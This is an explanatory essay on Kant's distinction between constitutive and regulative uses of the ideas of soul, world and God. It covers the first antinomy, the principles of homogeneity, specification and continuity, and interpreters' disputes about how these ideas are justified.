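# Kant's regulative ideas and the justification of belief and action without knowledge

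## What did Kant think we cannot know, and why do we keep asking?

The German philosopher Immanuel Kant (1724–1804) argued that nobody can know whether God exists, whether the soul is immortal, or what the world is like as a whole. He also argued that we are right to keep using the ideas of these things, and in some cases right to believe in them. Two of his notions support this second claim, and readers often confuse them. A regulative idea is a concept of something complete, such as the world as a whole, that guides inquiry or conduct even though nothing we experience can ever match it. A practical postulate is a proposition, such as that God exists, that Kant thinks anyone committed to the moral law has to accept without proof. Both depend on his account of what knowledge is and what its limits are.

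Kant was trained in the tradition of Gottfried Leibniz and Christian Wolff, who held that reasoning could establish truths about God, the soul and the world without help from the senses. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Immanuel Kant*, the scepticism of the Scottish philosopher David Hume broke his confidence in that programme, and he published hardly anything for a decade. The *Critique of Pure Reason* came out in 1781, and he revised it substantially for a second edition in 1787. Scholars cite the book by the page numbers of both editions, A for the first and B for the second, so A741/B769 means page 741 of the 1781 edition and page 769 of the 1787 edition. A single letter marks a passage that appears in only one edition, and roman numerals mark the prefaces. Scholars cite Kant's other works by the volume and page of the German Academy edition, so 5:162 means page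 162 of volume 5.

### Where knowledge stops

Kant holds that knowledge has two sources. The senses put us in touch with particular things, and he calls this contact intuition. The understanding supplies concepts, which apply to indefinitely many things, and combines them into judgements. Neither source can replace the other. Kant writes in the *Critique of Pure Reason*, "Thoughts without content are empty, intuitions without concepts are blind" (A51/B75).

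The astronomer William Herschel found the planet Uranus in the year the book appeared. Anyone before him could have coherently thought of a planet beyond Saturn, but the thought alone gave no knowledge of one. Herschel saw a small moving disc through his telescope and first took it for a comet. His observation became knowledge of a planet once astronomers had applied the right concept to it.

Kant limits knowledge to objects of possible experience, which include more than what people have actually seen. He accepts the unobservable entities of good scientific theories, since these too have a place in space. But he thinks we cannot know God, an immaterial soul or the world as a finished whole, because no observation could present any of them, however good the instruments.

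Kant ties this limit to his thesis that space and time are forms of our perception, not features that things have independently of us. Objects in space and time are therefore appearances. Things in themselves are objects, whether the same ones or others, as they are independently of our experience, and we know nothing about them. Appearances in this sense include things we ordinarily consider real. We ordinarily contrast the coloured band of a rainbow with the water droplets that really make it up, but for Kant the droplets are appearances too, because they have size, shape and position. So is whatever a physicist finds the droplets to be made of.

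Readers have disagreed about what the distinction means since 1782, when the first reviewers, Christian Garve and J. G. H. Feder, accused Kant of turning bodies into ideas in the mind, as George Berkeley had seemed to do. Some interpreters hold that appearances and things in themselves are two sets of objects, others that they are one set considered in two ways. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant's Transcendental Idealism*, there is probably no major question about Kant's philosophy on which scholars agree so little. One old difficulty is that Kant describes things in themselves as affecting our senses, which looks like knowledge about them. These disputes matter less than they may seem to for whether we can know God or the soul. A reader who thinks space and time are fully real can still accept that we know an object only if experience could supply something of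 it, which is enough to rule out knowledge of God.

### How a rule becomes a claim

Even if knowledge stops there, people keep asking about what lies beyond. In the first preface to the *Critique of Pure Reason*, Kant writes that human reason has the "peculiar fate" of facing questions it can neither ignore nor answer (Avii). He traces this fate to the ordinary process of drawing conclusions, not to carelessness.

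In the *Critique*, Kant takes the syllogism as his model of reason. One could learn from experience that Caius is mortal, but one can also derive it: all men are mortal, Caius is a man, therefore Caius is mortal (A322/B378). The derivation identifies the condition under which mortality belongs to Caius, namely his being a man. But "all men are mortal" is itself a judgement, and one can ask for its condition in turn. Men are mortal because they are animals, and animals are mortal perhaps because they are composite, and whatever is composite can break apart. Kant's own example has the same form: bodies are alterable because they are composite, and everything composite is alterable (A330/B387). Each answer is a new premise, and one can ask for its condition too.

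We can stop tracing the consequences of Caius's mortality wherever we like, because his mortality does not depend on them. But it does depend on all of its grounds, so whoever takes it as established seems committed to the whole series of premises above it being true (A331–2/B388–9). Kant therefore holds that we have no need to think of the totality of future events, but that we are compelled to think of the totality of conditions behind a present one. He calls whatever would complete that series the unconditioned. It might be a first member that depends on nothing further, or the entire series, which has nothing outside itself to depend on.

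Kant gives anyone who reasons the rule of looking for the unconditioned that would complete whatever conditioned knowledge they have (A307/B364). The rule is neither true nor false. It becomes a claim about the world when we assume that if something conditioned is given, the whole series of its conditions is given too, so the unconditioned is already there in things whether or not we ever reach it. Kant objects that this does not follow, because the meaning of "conditioned" implies that there is some condition, but not that the conditions make up a complete total.

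A genealogist who is told to find the parents of every ancestor can make sense of the instruction at each step. It is a further claim that a complete list of ancestors exists, whether or not it begins with a first couple, and no entry in a parish register could establish that. The claim is still hard to resist, because the ancestors seem to have been who they were whether or not anyone lists them. Kant thinks this reasoning would be right if we were dealing with things in themselves, but that among appearances the complete series is only set as a task (A498/B526).

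Kant calls it transcendental illusion when a rule that we need for ordering our knowledge looks like a fact about objects. Unlike a logical fallacy, this illusion persists after somebody points it out. The proposition that the world must have had a beginning keeps its appeal even after Kant has criticised it, just as the rising moon looks larger even to an astronomer who knows better (A297/B354). We can still avoid being deceived, as the astronomer does when he refrains from judging that the moon has grown.

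It is open to question whether this describes human beings in general or mainly eighteenth-century metaphysicians. Many people seem able to leave such questions alone. Kant claimed that those who profess indifference to metaphysics fall back into metaphysical assertions as soon as they think at all (Ax), but he offers little support for this. A safer claim is the logical one that explaining something by its conditions always leaves room to ask about those conditions.

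### Soul, world and God

Kant borrowed the word "idea" from Plato and used it for a necessary concept of reason to which no object in sense experience can correspond (A327/B383). He arrives at three ideas because he counts three kinds of syllogism, and tracing each kind back through its conditions leads to a different idea. The first kind attaches a property to a subject, and leads back to a subject that is never a property of anything else. Applied to our own thinking, this is the soul. The second kind has the form "if this, then that", which leads to conditions of conditions and so to the world as the complete series of appearances. The third kind has the form "either this or that". It divides up a field of possibilities, and completing the division leads to God.

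To specify a thing completely, one would have to determine, for every possible property, whether the thing has it. This supposes a stock of all possible properties, which we come to picture as a single being that contains all reality and from which every limited thing takes its share (A572/B600). Kant concedes that this route from a form of syllogism to God looks paradoxical at first (A336/B393). The three kinds of syllogism also match the three branches of the metaphysics he had learned more neatly than one would expect from an unforced derivation. But a critic can reject the claim that there are exactly three ideas and still accept that the search for complete explanations produces ideas of this kind.

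Each idea had its own science. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant's Critique of Metaphysics*, Kant's central complaint is that metaphysicians mistake the idea for an object that exists apart from their thinking. Rational psychologists start from "I think" and conclude that the soul is a simple, lasting substance. The "I" is always the subject of my thoughts, but this is a feature of how I represent myself, and it does not give me an object whose nature I could examine. Rational cosmologists ask whether the world is finite or infinite, and can apparently refute either answer, because both sides assume that the world exists as a completed whole that could be measured. Rational theologians have three proofs of God. The ontological proof claims that God contains every reality, that existence is a reality, and that God therefore exists. Kant answers that existence does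 not enlarge the concept of a thing (A598/B626); an engineer who adds "and it exists" to the description of a bridge has not added a feature to the design. The cosmological proof claims that if anything exists, an absolutely necessary being exists, and that since I exist, there is such a being. Its defenders must then show that this being contains all reality, and Kant thinks they can do so only by relying on the ontological proof. The argument from design can show at most that the world has an architect, not that it has a creator (A627/B655), and its defenders also need the ontological proof to go further.

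Kant has separate objections to the first stage of the cosmological proof, in which a defender may try to establish that a necessary being exists before asking what it is. This stage applies the concept of a cause, which we know how to use within experience, to something outside experience. It also infers a first cause from our failure to make sense of an endless series of causes, and this inference is another instance of transcendental illusion. The first objection depends on the requirement that experience must be able to supply the object, so a philosopher who rejects that requirement will not be persuaded by it.

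### Thinking without knowing

None of this shows that there is no God and no soul. Kant separates thinking an object from knowing it. I can think whatever I please so long as I do not contradict myself, but to know an object, I must be able to prove that it is really possible and not just free of contradiction (Bxxvi). Freedom is his main example. If the things we experience were things in themselves, natural causes would determine the human will without exception, and calling it free would be a contradiction. Once we distinguish appearances from things in themselves, we can hold that natural causes determine the will's visible acts and still think of the same will, as it is in itself, as free. This removes a disproof of freedom without giving evidence for it, and Kant holds that morality needs no more than this from theoretical philosophy. He writes in the second preface that he had to "deny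 knowledge, in order to make room for faith" (Bxxx), where "faith" translates *Glaube*, his word for firm assent that rests on the needs of action and not on evidence.

The Swiss philosopher Johann Georg Sulzer had hoped that somebody would one day find conclusive proofs of God and of a future life. Kant was certain that nobody would ever prove either these claims or their opposites (A741–2/B769–70). To prove that there is no supreme being, an atheist would have to prove that one is impossible, and he has no more access than the theist to facts beyond all experience. Kant says he would eagerly read a gifted author who claimed to have refuted God's existence, freedom and the hope of a future life, though he would know before opening the book that the argument failed. He would not read the orthodox reply at all (A753/B781).

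Many atheists will feel that this argument does not apply to them, because they do not claim to have proved God impossible. They say that they need not accept a proposition without evidence, or that the amount of suffering in the world counts against God's existence. Kant also denies that an opponent can show God's nonexistence to be more likely than his existence (A739–40/B767–8), but this is plausible only if God's existence would make no difference to anything we observe. Kant also takes for granted that the concept of God is consistent. Someone could argue for atheism by showing that it contradicts itself, which would require no knowledge of what lies beyond experience. By Kant's own test, such a God would not even be thinkable.

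Kant gives the believer a slight advantage over her opponent, because she has an "interest of reason" in her favour to which her opponent cannot appeal (A741/B769). But an interest is not evidence, and the opponent may fairly ask why it should count towards holding anything true.

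## What is the difference between a constitutive and a regulative principle?

Kant thinks that in theoretical inquiry, an interest of reason can justify a rule for what to look for without justifying any claim about what exists. In Kant's terms, a constitutive principle is one we take to state what objects are like, so that if it holds, we know something about them. A regulative principle directs how we inquire or act and gives us no knowledge of the object it mentions.

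Kant calls it a constitutive principle to assume that the whole series of conditions behind a given thing is already there among the appearances, and he thinks no such principle is valid. He keeps only the rule that we should go on from each condition to a further one and never treat anything we reach as unconditioned. He calls this a regulative principle of reason because it concerns "what we ought to do" in the search and makes no claim in advance about the object (A508–9/B536–7).

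"Constitutive" and "regulative" name two uses of an idea more than two kinds of principle. Kant says that an idea of reason is never mistaken in itself, and that only our use of it can take us beyond possible experience (A643/B671). The idea of a complete series of conditions can be used constitutively, to claim that all the conditions are given, or regulatively, as a rule for seeking them. Strictly, the idea stays the same while the principle changes, and Kant says that the principle "has to be amended" before we can keep it (A508/B536). The philosopher John Searle later used the same two words for a different distinction. His regulative rules govern what people could do anyway, such as driving, while his constitutive rules make an activity possible at all, as the rules of chess do.

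### Is the world finite or infinite?

Kant develops the distinction most fully in discussing the first antinomy. An antinomy is a pair of opposed claims, each with a seemingly good proof. Here one side claims that the world has a beginning in time and a limit in space, and the other that it is infinite in both (A426–7/B454–5).

In Kant's presentation, each side argues by refuting the other. If the world had no beginning, an infinite series of states would have been completed by now, but an infinite series cannot be completed one member at a time, so the world must have begun. If it did begin, an empty time would have come before it. No moment of an empty time differs from any other in a way that could explain why the world arose then, so the world cannot have begun. The arguments about space are similar. To think of an infinite world as a whole, we would have to finish adding up its parts,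 which would take an infinite time. A finite world would be bounded by empty space, which is not an object and so cannot bound anything.

Kant accepts both refutations and looks for an assumption that the two sides share. Saying that every body smells either good or bad overlooks bodies that have no smell. Likewise, "finite" and "infinite" both ascribe a size to the world as a whole. If appearances do not make up a whole with a size of its own, both descriptions are false (A503–5/B531–3). We can still correctly deny that the world is infinite, so long as we do not infer that it is finite.

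Kant also explains why we should blame the claims and not our powers of search. A world without a beginning is too large for any search to cover, and a world with one is too small, because we can still ask what came before the beginning. When a coat does not fit, we say the coat is too short, not that the man is too tall. Kant thinks claims about the world must likewise fit possible experience (A486–90/B514–18).

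He then uses this result to argue for his own idealism. If the world existed as a whole in itself, it would be finite or infinite. It is neither, so it does not exist in that way, and objects in space and time are only appearances (A506–7/B534–5). This argument works only if both refutations succeed, and both are open to doubt. If the past had no beginning, there was no moment at which an infinite task began, and only a finite time separates any past state from the present. If the world did have a beginning, time may have begun with it, so that no empty time preceded it. Kant knew this reply from the followers of Leibniz and insisted that a limit to the world still requires an empty time and space outside it (A431–3/B459–61). But in 1917 Albert Einstein described a universe whose space is finite but has no edge, like the surface of a globe. Such a world needs no empty space around it.

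A reader who rejects the argument for idealism on these grounds can still keep the distinction between claim and rule, which requires only that a person can look for a further condition without holding that a complete series of conditions exists. But the rule has its own assumption, that we can never experience an absolute limit, because that would require perceiving a void (A517/B545). Kant even concludes that the world has no first beginning and no outermost limit, which seems to make one side of the antinomy right after all. He replies that the defenders of that side went on to infer an actual infinity, whereas he says only that the search can always continue (A520–1/B548–9).

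This is why Kant distinguishes an infinite search from an indefinite one. When I divide a body, the whole body is in front of me with all its parts contained in it, so I will always find further parts and the division goes on to infinity. Kant denies, however, that the body consists of infinitely many parts before anyone divides it. When I trace a family back, I start with only a living descendant, and I cannot say in advance that there will always be another ancestor. I can say only that nothing so far gives me a reason to regard the series as closed, so I must ask about the parents of each person I find (A511–14/B539–42).

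### What changes when we adopt the rule

Imagine three astronomers whose telescopes show nothing beyond a certain distance. One is convinced that the world is finite, and may conclude that she has reached its edge. Another is convinced that it is infinite, so she will assume that there are more stars too faint to see, and no survey could change her mind. The third has no opinion about whether it is finite or infinite, and looks for an instrument that could tell her whether the region is empty or its stars are too faint to see. If she finds good evidence that a certain star is the most distant one, she can accept this and ask why the stars stop there.

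Kant allows the third astronomer's last step. The rule requires only that we explain appearances by further appearances, including those too weak for us to perceive. We need not believe that we will never find a first pair of human beings or an outermost sun (A522/B550). A genealogist who somehow established that a certain couple were the first human beings would therefore have completed the family tree, but she would still have to ask what natural process produced them and could not say that they had no cause.

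Kant calls the mistake of treating such a point as final "lazy reason," the ancient logicians' name for the argument that if you are fated to recover from an illness, you will recover whether or not you call a doctor. He applies the name to any principle that leads us to regard an investigation into nature as complete (A689–90/B717–18). His example is the philosopher who explains why a person remains the same through every change by saying that the soul is a simple substance, and who then has no reason to study how mental states are connected.

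The third astronomer seems to behave just like the second, since both keep looking, and Kant partly agrees. He says that if the rule gives us the widest use of our understanding in experience, the result will be "much the same" as if we had a truth about objects in themselves (A516–17/B544–5). But the two astronomers differ when the search finds nothing, because only the one who believes the world is infinite then has to explain the failure. They also differ in what they can honestly say if asked how big the world is. Neither has to search for ever. An astronomer who runs out of money can stop without breaking the rule, provided she does not claim that the last star she catalogued marks the limit of the world.

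Replacing claims with rules also removes some disagreements. Suppose one naturalist always looks for what different organisms have in common, and another always looks for the differences between similar ones. If each presents his habit as an insight into nature, they contradict each other. Kant thinks that they are usually following two maxims, or rules that a person adopts, and that both maxims serve the same interest in well-ordered knowledge (A666–8/B694–6). One person can follow both at different times. But Kant also applies the point to the dispute over whether nations and families have inherited characteristics or owe their differences to outward circumstances, and says that the matter lies too deep for anyone to have insight into it. Geneticists have since investigated many questions of that kind by experiment. The fact that no evidence has yet settled a question therefore doesn't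 show that it is about which rule to follow.

### Causes and substances

Earlier in the *Critique of Pure Reason*, Kant uses "constitutive" and "regulative" to distinguish between principles of the understanding, which apply directly to things we perceive. This has confused many readers, because the principles he calls regulative there are constitutive by his later standard.

Two of these principles are that everything we perceive has a size and that whatever we sense has some degree of strength. Kant calls them constitutive because they allow us to construct a magnitude out of units, as when we work out the brightness of sunlight by adding together many thousands of moonlights. The principles that substance persists through change and that every change has a cause do not allow this, because they concern the existence of things and how one thing's existence depends on another's, and we cannot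 construct existence. Kant contrasts them with a proportion in arithmetic. If 2 is to 4 as 3 is to an unknown number, we can work out that the number is 6. But if a window breaks, we know from the principle of causality that something came before and made it break, and we cannot calculate that it was, say, a stone. The principle gives us "a rule for seeking" the cause in experience and a mark by which to recognise it, but we still have to look for it (A179–80/B222).

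For Kant, causality is more than a guide to research like the rule about ancestors. He later says that the principles of causality and substance are regulative for intuition, that is, for what the senses present, but constitutive for experience, because without them we could not experience an ordered world of events (A664/B692). So for Kant we know that every event in nature has a cause, and we can often find and examine that cause. An idea of reason, by contrast, gives us no knowledge that its object exists, and no experience could present that object. Ideas therefore have no constitutive use in theoretical knowledge (A644/B672).

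Gary Banham's *Regulative Principles and Regulative Ideas* defends the coherence of this double usage against Paul Guyer. Guyer reads Kant as holding that constitutive principles of the understanding are determinate and regulative ones indeterminate. The principle of causality, for example, assures us that an event has some cause without specifying which. Guyer argues that Kant cannot justify this contrast, so the distinction collapses. One can see the difficulty, since the constitutive principle that everything we perceive has some size does not specify the size either. Banham replies that Guyer bases his reading on a single remark, and that constitutive principles are rules for constructing magnitudes, while regulative ones are rules for connecting perceptions into experience. He does think that indeterminacy distinguishes the ideas of reason, because we can only approach the complete unity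 they represent and cannot say how far it extends.

Banham seems right that construction is the main point. This answers the objection about size, because we can construct a size from units but cannot construct a cause. However, Kant's comparison with arithmetic also depends on our knowing our relation to an unknown item and not the item itself, so Guyer has more evidence than a single remark.

Like the principle of causality, the ideas seem to be necessary for experience, so we also can't distinguish the two by saying that we could do without the ideas. Kant writes that if things were so various that nobody could find the slightest similarity between them, we would have no general concepts and therefore no experience (A653–4/B681–2). He infers that in using concepts at all we already presuppose some unity in nature. Banham accordingly agrees with Ido Geiger that the idea of systematic unity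 is a necessary condition of experience but not constitutive of it. *Kant on the Theoretical Use of the Ideas of Reason* similarly criticizes interpreters for usually treating the ideas as an aid to scientific research and overlooking their part in ordinary knowledge.

### Rules for thinking and assumptions about nature

Kant links the regulative use of ideas to reasoning that runs in the opposite direction to the syllogism about Caius. In the syllogism, we already know that all men are mortal and derive the particular case. Kant calls this the apodictic use of reason, meaning that the conclusion follows necessarily. In the hypothetical use, we are certain of the particular cases but not yet of the universal proposition. We test the cases against it, and if all those we know of follow from it, we infer that it holds generally, including for cases we have not met. This inference does not prove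 the proposition, because nobody can survey all its consequences, so Kant classes the hypothetical use as regulative (A646–7/B674–5).

Kant illustrates this with the psychology of his day. The mind appears to have many powers, such as memory, imagination and wit, and we may ask whether memory is only imagination combined with consciousness. By reducing one power to another, we move towards a single basic power. We must look for such a power, but we do not assert that there must be one (A648–9/B676–7). The proposal about memory could be wrong, but the idea of a single basic power is harder to give up. Kant observes that people go on presupposing it even after every attempt at reduction has failed (A650/B678).

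Kant calls a principle "logical" if it is about how to arrange our knowledge and "transcendental" if it is about the objects themselves (A648/B676). For example, it is a logical principle that we should group species under a smaller number of common kinds, and a transcendental principle that things in nature are similar enough to form such kinds. Marcus Willaschek argues that this distinction is separate from the one between regulative and constitutive principles, although readers often assume that logical principles are the regulative ones and transcendental principles the constitutive ones. We can use a transcendental principle either as knowledge of objects or as an assumption that guides our research, and only its use as knowledge is constitutive. A botanist can sort plants into kinds for convenience, proceed on the assumption that nature contains kinds, or claim to know that it does,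 and Kant objects only to the claim to know. His wording supports Willaschek, since he calls it a legitimate regulative principle to regard order as "grounded in nature as such", provided we leave open where and how far it extends (A668/B696).

Kant thinks we need the assumption about nature as well as the rule for sorting. He argues that we would have no right to treat nature's many powers as one power in disguise if we thought it equally possible that they had nothing in common (A650–1/B678–9). This argument looks too quick, because I can search the house for my keys without assuming that they are there, as long as I am not sure that they are somewhere else. If the assumption is necessary, the better argument for it is the one about concepts, that we cannot begin to sort things unless some of them are alike. That argument supports assuming that nature has some order, but not that a single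 principle underlies everything in it.

### Assuming something for a purpose

Kant draws a distinction, which he calls subtle but of great importance, to explain how we can assume something about objects without making a claim about them. We may have sufficient grounds to assume something relatively, for the sake of ordering our experience, without having the right to assume it absolutely, as a thing that exists in itself (A676/B704). Kant's chief example is a supreme intelligence. A naturalist may connect the facts of nature as if a supreme intelligence had arranged them, because she then looks for order she might otherwise miss. She has no concept of what such a being would be like in itself, and only pictures its relation to the world by analogy with causes she knows. Kant says that we misunderstand the idea if we take it as the assertion "or even as the assumption of a real thing" (A681/B709).

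Likewise, a psychologist may use the idea of the soul to connect a person's thoughts and feelings as if they belonged to one simple and lasting substance. She may not derive any particular feeling from that substance, and must explain it by other mental states (A672–3/B700–1). This is an as-if use of the idea, because she proceeds as though a proposition were true without asserting it.

Physicists do something comparable when they calculate the flight of a spinning ring as if all its mass were at the centre, where there is no matter. But they know this is false, whereas Kant holds that we cannot know whether there is a God or a simple soul. Interpreters disagree about whether every regulative use of an idea involves supposing something false.

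The idea of the world gives the most trouble. Kant sees no contradiction in the ideas of the soul and God, so only a lack of grounds prevents us from assuming their objects absolutely. But assuming that the world exists as a completed whole leads back to the antinomy (A673/B701). Stephen Howard, in *The cosmological ideas in Kant's critical philosophy*, argues that the cosmological ideas differ fundamentally from the other two classes and that each has two distinct regulative uses. Kant himself gives them more than one use. When we explain events in nature, we should treat the series of causes as if it were infinite. When we consider what someone ought to do, we may treat a series of events as if it began with that person's free decision (A685/B713).

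Someone who makes only a relative assumption of a supreme intelligence does not thereby believe in God. She could drop the assumption when she leaves the laboratory, and it would not justify her in praying. Those who accept God's existence as a practical postulate, however, do believe that God exists, on moral grounds. In the *Critique of Practical Reason* (1788), Kant says that ideas which are merely regulative for theoretical reason become constitutive for practical purposes (5:135), though he still denies that this gives anyone theoretical knowledge of God.

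## How can an idea guide inquiry when nothing in experience answers to it?

A naturalist who supposes a supreme intelligence only for the sake of her research will never observe such a being and must not explain anything by its decisions, so it is unclear how the supposition helps her. Kant takes up this problem in the Appendix to the Transcendental Dialectic, the part of the *Critique of Pure Reason* that follows his attack on the supposed sciences of the soul, the world and God. He thinks an idea gives an investigator the thought of complete knowledge, which she can compare with her present knowledge to see what is missing.

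### The imaginary focus

Kant compares an idea to a point on which the lines of many separate inquiries converge. He calls it a *focus imaginarius*, or imaginary focus, because it lies outside possible experience and our concepts only seem to come from it, as if their source were an object beyond nature (A644/B672). He likens this to a mirror, in which things appear to be behind the glass. A driver who looks in her rear-view mirror sees a lorry that seems to be in front of her. She needs this illusion to see what is behind her, and it would deceive her only if she believed the lorry was ahead and braked to avoid it.

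The driver can also turn her head and look at the real lorry, but nobody can check the idea of God by looking at God. The comparison therefore leaves open whether anything real corresponds to an idea, and interpreters still disagree about this.

Kant distinguishes two kinds of unity. Our knowledge has distributive unity when we connect each event with its cause and each thing with its properties, and collective unity when we also think of all these pieces as parts of one whole, in which each has its place. Surveyors who sketch a city street by street may make no mistakes, but if they draw on a single sheet, they will also see the blank areas and the sketches that do not fit together. Kant says that we "interrogate nature in accordance with these ideas" and consider our knowledge defective until it matches them (A645–6/B673–4).

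Kant gives an example from chemistry. Nobody finds pure earth, water or air, but chemists need these concepts to work out how much each substance contributes to an effect. McLaughlin (2014), in *Transcendental Presuppositions and Ideas of Reason*, applies the same point to Galileo, who could treat a bronze ball rolling down a parchment-lined chute as a point sliding without friction. A chemist, however, can measure how far a sample is from being pure water, but we cannot measure how far our knowledge is from being complete. Kant says we approach the ideas only "asymptotically", as a curve approaches a line it never meets (A663/B691). To use an idea as a guide, we only need to compare theories. Newton explained falling bodies and the motions of the planets by the same laws, so we can say that his theory unifies more than Kepler's without knowing how much remains to be unified.

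### Three principles for ordering nature

Kant names three principles that direct an investigator towards a complete system: homogeneity, specification and continuity (A657–8/B685–6).

The principle of homogeneity is that we should look for a common kind above any two kinds that seem different. Philosophers already knew a version of it, often called Ockham's razor, as the maxim that one should not multiply basic principles without need. Kant mentions the chemists who had reduced all salts to acids and alkalis and were trying to show that even these were forms of one material. They had also reduced the earths, the materials of stones and metals, from three kinds to two, and still suspected a single kind behind both (A652–3/B680–1). But in 1789 Antoine Lavoisier listed five earths among the substances that nobody had managed to decompose. Chemists still kept looking for something common to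 different substances, and they now explain all the elements as combinations of protons, neutrons and electrons.

Kant's principle of specification is that we should look for further kinds within every kind and never treat a species as the lowest. He argues that a concept contains only what several things have in common, so it always leaves open how they differ (A655–6/B683–4). He claims that chemists could discover that there are different absorbent earths, such as chalk and muriatic earth, only because they already expected such differences (A657/B685). This is too strong, since someone might have noticed by accident that one powder behaved oddly. But a chemist who expected no differences could have blamed a dirty sample, and she would have had no reason to compare two powders that looked alike.

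Kant's principle of continuity is that we should look for an intermediate kind between any two kinds, so that we can pass from one to the other by small steps. He derives it from the other two principles. If all kinds fall under a single highest kind, and every kind divides into further kinds, then no kind stands apart from the rest. He infers that there are always intermediate species between any two (A659/B687). But his argument shows only that all kinds are related, not that there is always an intermediate between two of them. A librarian could arrange all her books under one heading and keep dividing them into smaller classes without having a book halfway between a cookery book and an atlas.

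### From circles to comets

Kant's best illustration of how the principles work together is the study of orbits (A662–3/B690–1). Imperfect observations first lead us to think that the planets move in circles, but better observations show deviations. We could have recorded each deviation as a separate irregularity, but we assume that the true path is related to a circle and look for a shape that we can reach by changing the circle gradually according to a fixed rule. This leads us to the ellipse.

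Comets deviate much more. Kant writes that observers had not seen them return on such paths, although Halley's comet had come back in 1758, as Edmond Halley had predicted. We therefore suppose that a comet follows a parabola, which our observations cannot distinguish from a very long ellipse. These paths form a family of related shapes, so we look for a single cause behind them and find it in gravitation. We then use gravitation to explain the small departures from these paths too. Finally, we go beyond the evidence and imagine comets that follow hyperbolas, leave our solar system and travel from sun to sun.

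In modern notation, all these paths have the equation r = p / (1 + e cos θ). Here r is the distance from the sun, θ is the angle measured from the point of closest approach, p sets the size of the orbit, and e, the eccentricity, sets its shape. The path is a circle if e is 0, an ellipse if e is between 0 and 1, a parabola if e is 1, and a hyperbola if e is greater than 1. Gradually increasing e from 0 therefore produces the whole series. The eccentricity is about 0.017 for the earth's orbit and about 0.97 for that of Halley's comet.

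The example makes discovery look easier than it was. Many curves are close to a circle, and the principle of continuity does not single out the ellipse. Kepler tried an egg-shaped orbit for Mars before he settled on an ellipse, and he used Tycho Brahe's observations to decide between them. So the principle can guide the search, but we need observations to determine which curve is correct. Meer (2021), in *Transzendentalphilosophie als kritische Bestimmung des Standpunkts*, likewise argues that astronomy needs both constitutive and regulative principles. We know from the principle of causality that every deviation has a cause, but not that one cause accounts for all of them.

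Kant thought that experience could never confirm that comets travel from sun to sun on hyperbolic paths. In 2019 astronomers observed the comet Borisov, which came from outside the solar system on a hyperbolic path with an eccentricity greater than 3. The existence of such paths was therefore an ordinary hypothesis that nobody in Kant's time had the instruments to test. The idea of a complete system of nature is different, because no single observation could show that the system was complete.

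The search for one fundamental power of the mind can reveal differences instead. Kant says that the more the effects of two powers turn out to be the same, the more likely they are to be one power (A649/B677). But psychologists have found differences within memory. After brain surgery, the American patient Henry Molaison could hardly form new memories of events, yet the psychologist Brenda Milner found that he improved with practice at a drawing task. Kant pairs homogeneity with specification because an investigator who looks only for unity might miss such differences.

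### As if there were a soul, a world and a God

In the second part of the Appendix, Kant gives a rule for each of the ideas of the soul, the world and God (A672–3/B700–1). A psychologist should connect mental states as if they belonged to one lasting substance, and anyone who studies nature should proceed as if the series of causes had no first member. We may allow that nature has a ground outside it, but we must never use that ground to explain anything in nature. For the idea of God, we should regard everything we could experience as if it formed a single whole that depended on one creative reason outside it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on Kant's critique of metaphysics, the idea of the soul guides psychology, the idea of the world guides physics, and the idea of God guides us in uniting the two in one science.

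Kant illustrates the use of the idea of God with the shape of the earth, which is slightly flattened at the poles. If we study the earth as if a wise author had designed it, we may ask what purpose the flattening serves. He answers that the bulge at the equator acts like an enormous mountain and keeps the smaller mountains thrown up by earthquakes from noticeably shifting the earth's axis. But we still explain the bulge by the equilibrium of the earth's mass when it was fluid (A687/B715). We have used the idea of a designer to discover a fact about the earth's stability, but not to explain it.

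When we use the idea of God to guide inquiry, Kant says, it must make no difference to us whether we say that God wisely willed an arrangement or that nature wisely arranged it (A699/B727). Someone who believed in God, on moral or any other grounds, would care greatly which was true.

It is also unclear why this rule needs God in particular. Kant introduced God as the being that contains all reality, which is not obviously the same as an intelligence that designs things for a purpose. *Kant's Regulative Metaphysics of God and the Systematic Lawfulness of Nature* (2019) examines how the two are connected and notes that other writers have given the question little attention.

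### Must nature be orderly?

These examples show that the principles are useful, but Kant also argues that we are entitled to them. We cannot reason unless we look for unity among our rules. Without reason, we could not use our understanding coherently, and without that coherence, we would have no sufficient criterion of empirical truth. He concludes that we must presuppose the systematic unity of nature as "objectively valid" and necessary (A651/B679).

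Suppose an astronomer records a comet some way from where she expected it. She has to decide whether she has made a discovery or her telescope is faulty. She can compare her record only with other observations, what she knows about lenses and the laws of motion, not with the comet as it is apart from all observation. If these had no bearing on one another, she could not recognise an error.

The principle that every event has a cause does not guarantee the regularities an inquirer needs. As McLaughlin points out, a world without any usable regularities could still exist in space and time, and everything in it could still have a cause. Each event might follow from its cause under a law that never applied again. We could not learn anything from such a world, because no past case would resemble a new one.

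Needing order does not by itself show that there is any. A castaway who will die without fresh water has to act on the assumption that there is some on the island, and he may still die of thirst. Kant's argument has more support, because we often succeed in telling true reports from false ones. That success is evidence of order, just as surviving on the island for ten years would be good evidence of water. McLaughlin argues similarly that if we can use the principles at all, what they presuppose about nature cannot be completely wrong. He adds that the argument concerns whether it is rational to look for a system, not whether one exists. It would make no sense to sort things that one believed nobody could sort.

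Our success so far shows only that the things we have met are similar enough for us to form concepts of them and check our judgements. Like the argument from concepts, it does not show that nature is a single system, because we could have the same success in a world with several orderly but unrelated sciences. Nor does it guarantee that our successes will continue. Kant says that a world in which we could find no similarities is conceivable, and that we cannot know in advance how much similarity there is (A653–4/B681–2). He also calls the validity of the three principles "objective but indeterminate" (A663/B691). Pickering (2011), in *The Idea of the Systematic Unity of Nature as a Transcendental Illusion*, observes that Kant seems to say both that the idea of nature's unity is transcendental and that it is not. He defends Kant against the charge of contradiction and treats the idea as a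 transcendental illusion.

Kant calls this kind of justification a "deduction", a term he took from the law, where it meant a written defence of a claim. He had given a deduction of concepts such as cause by arguing that we could not experience objects without them. He says that the three principles can have no transcendental deduction, because they contain ideas (A663–4/B691–2). A few pages later, he says that the ideas must have some kind of deduction if they are to be more than empty thoughts, and he supplies one (A669–71/B697–9). McLaughlin explains that the refusal concerns the three principles, while the deduction concerns the soul, the world and God. Meer (2019), in *Taking Detours through the "Transcendental Dialectic"*, traces the refusal to an earlier passage where Kant rules out an objective deduction of the ideas but says that we can derive them from the nature of our reason (A336/B393).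 So Kant can consistently deny that experience requires these ideas and still defend their use in another way.

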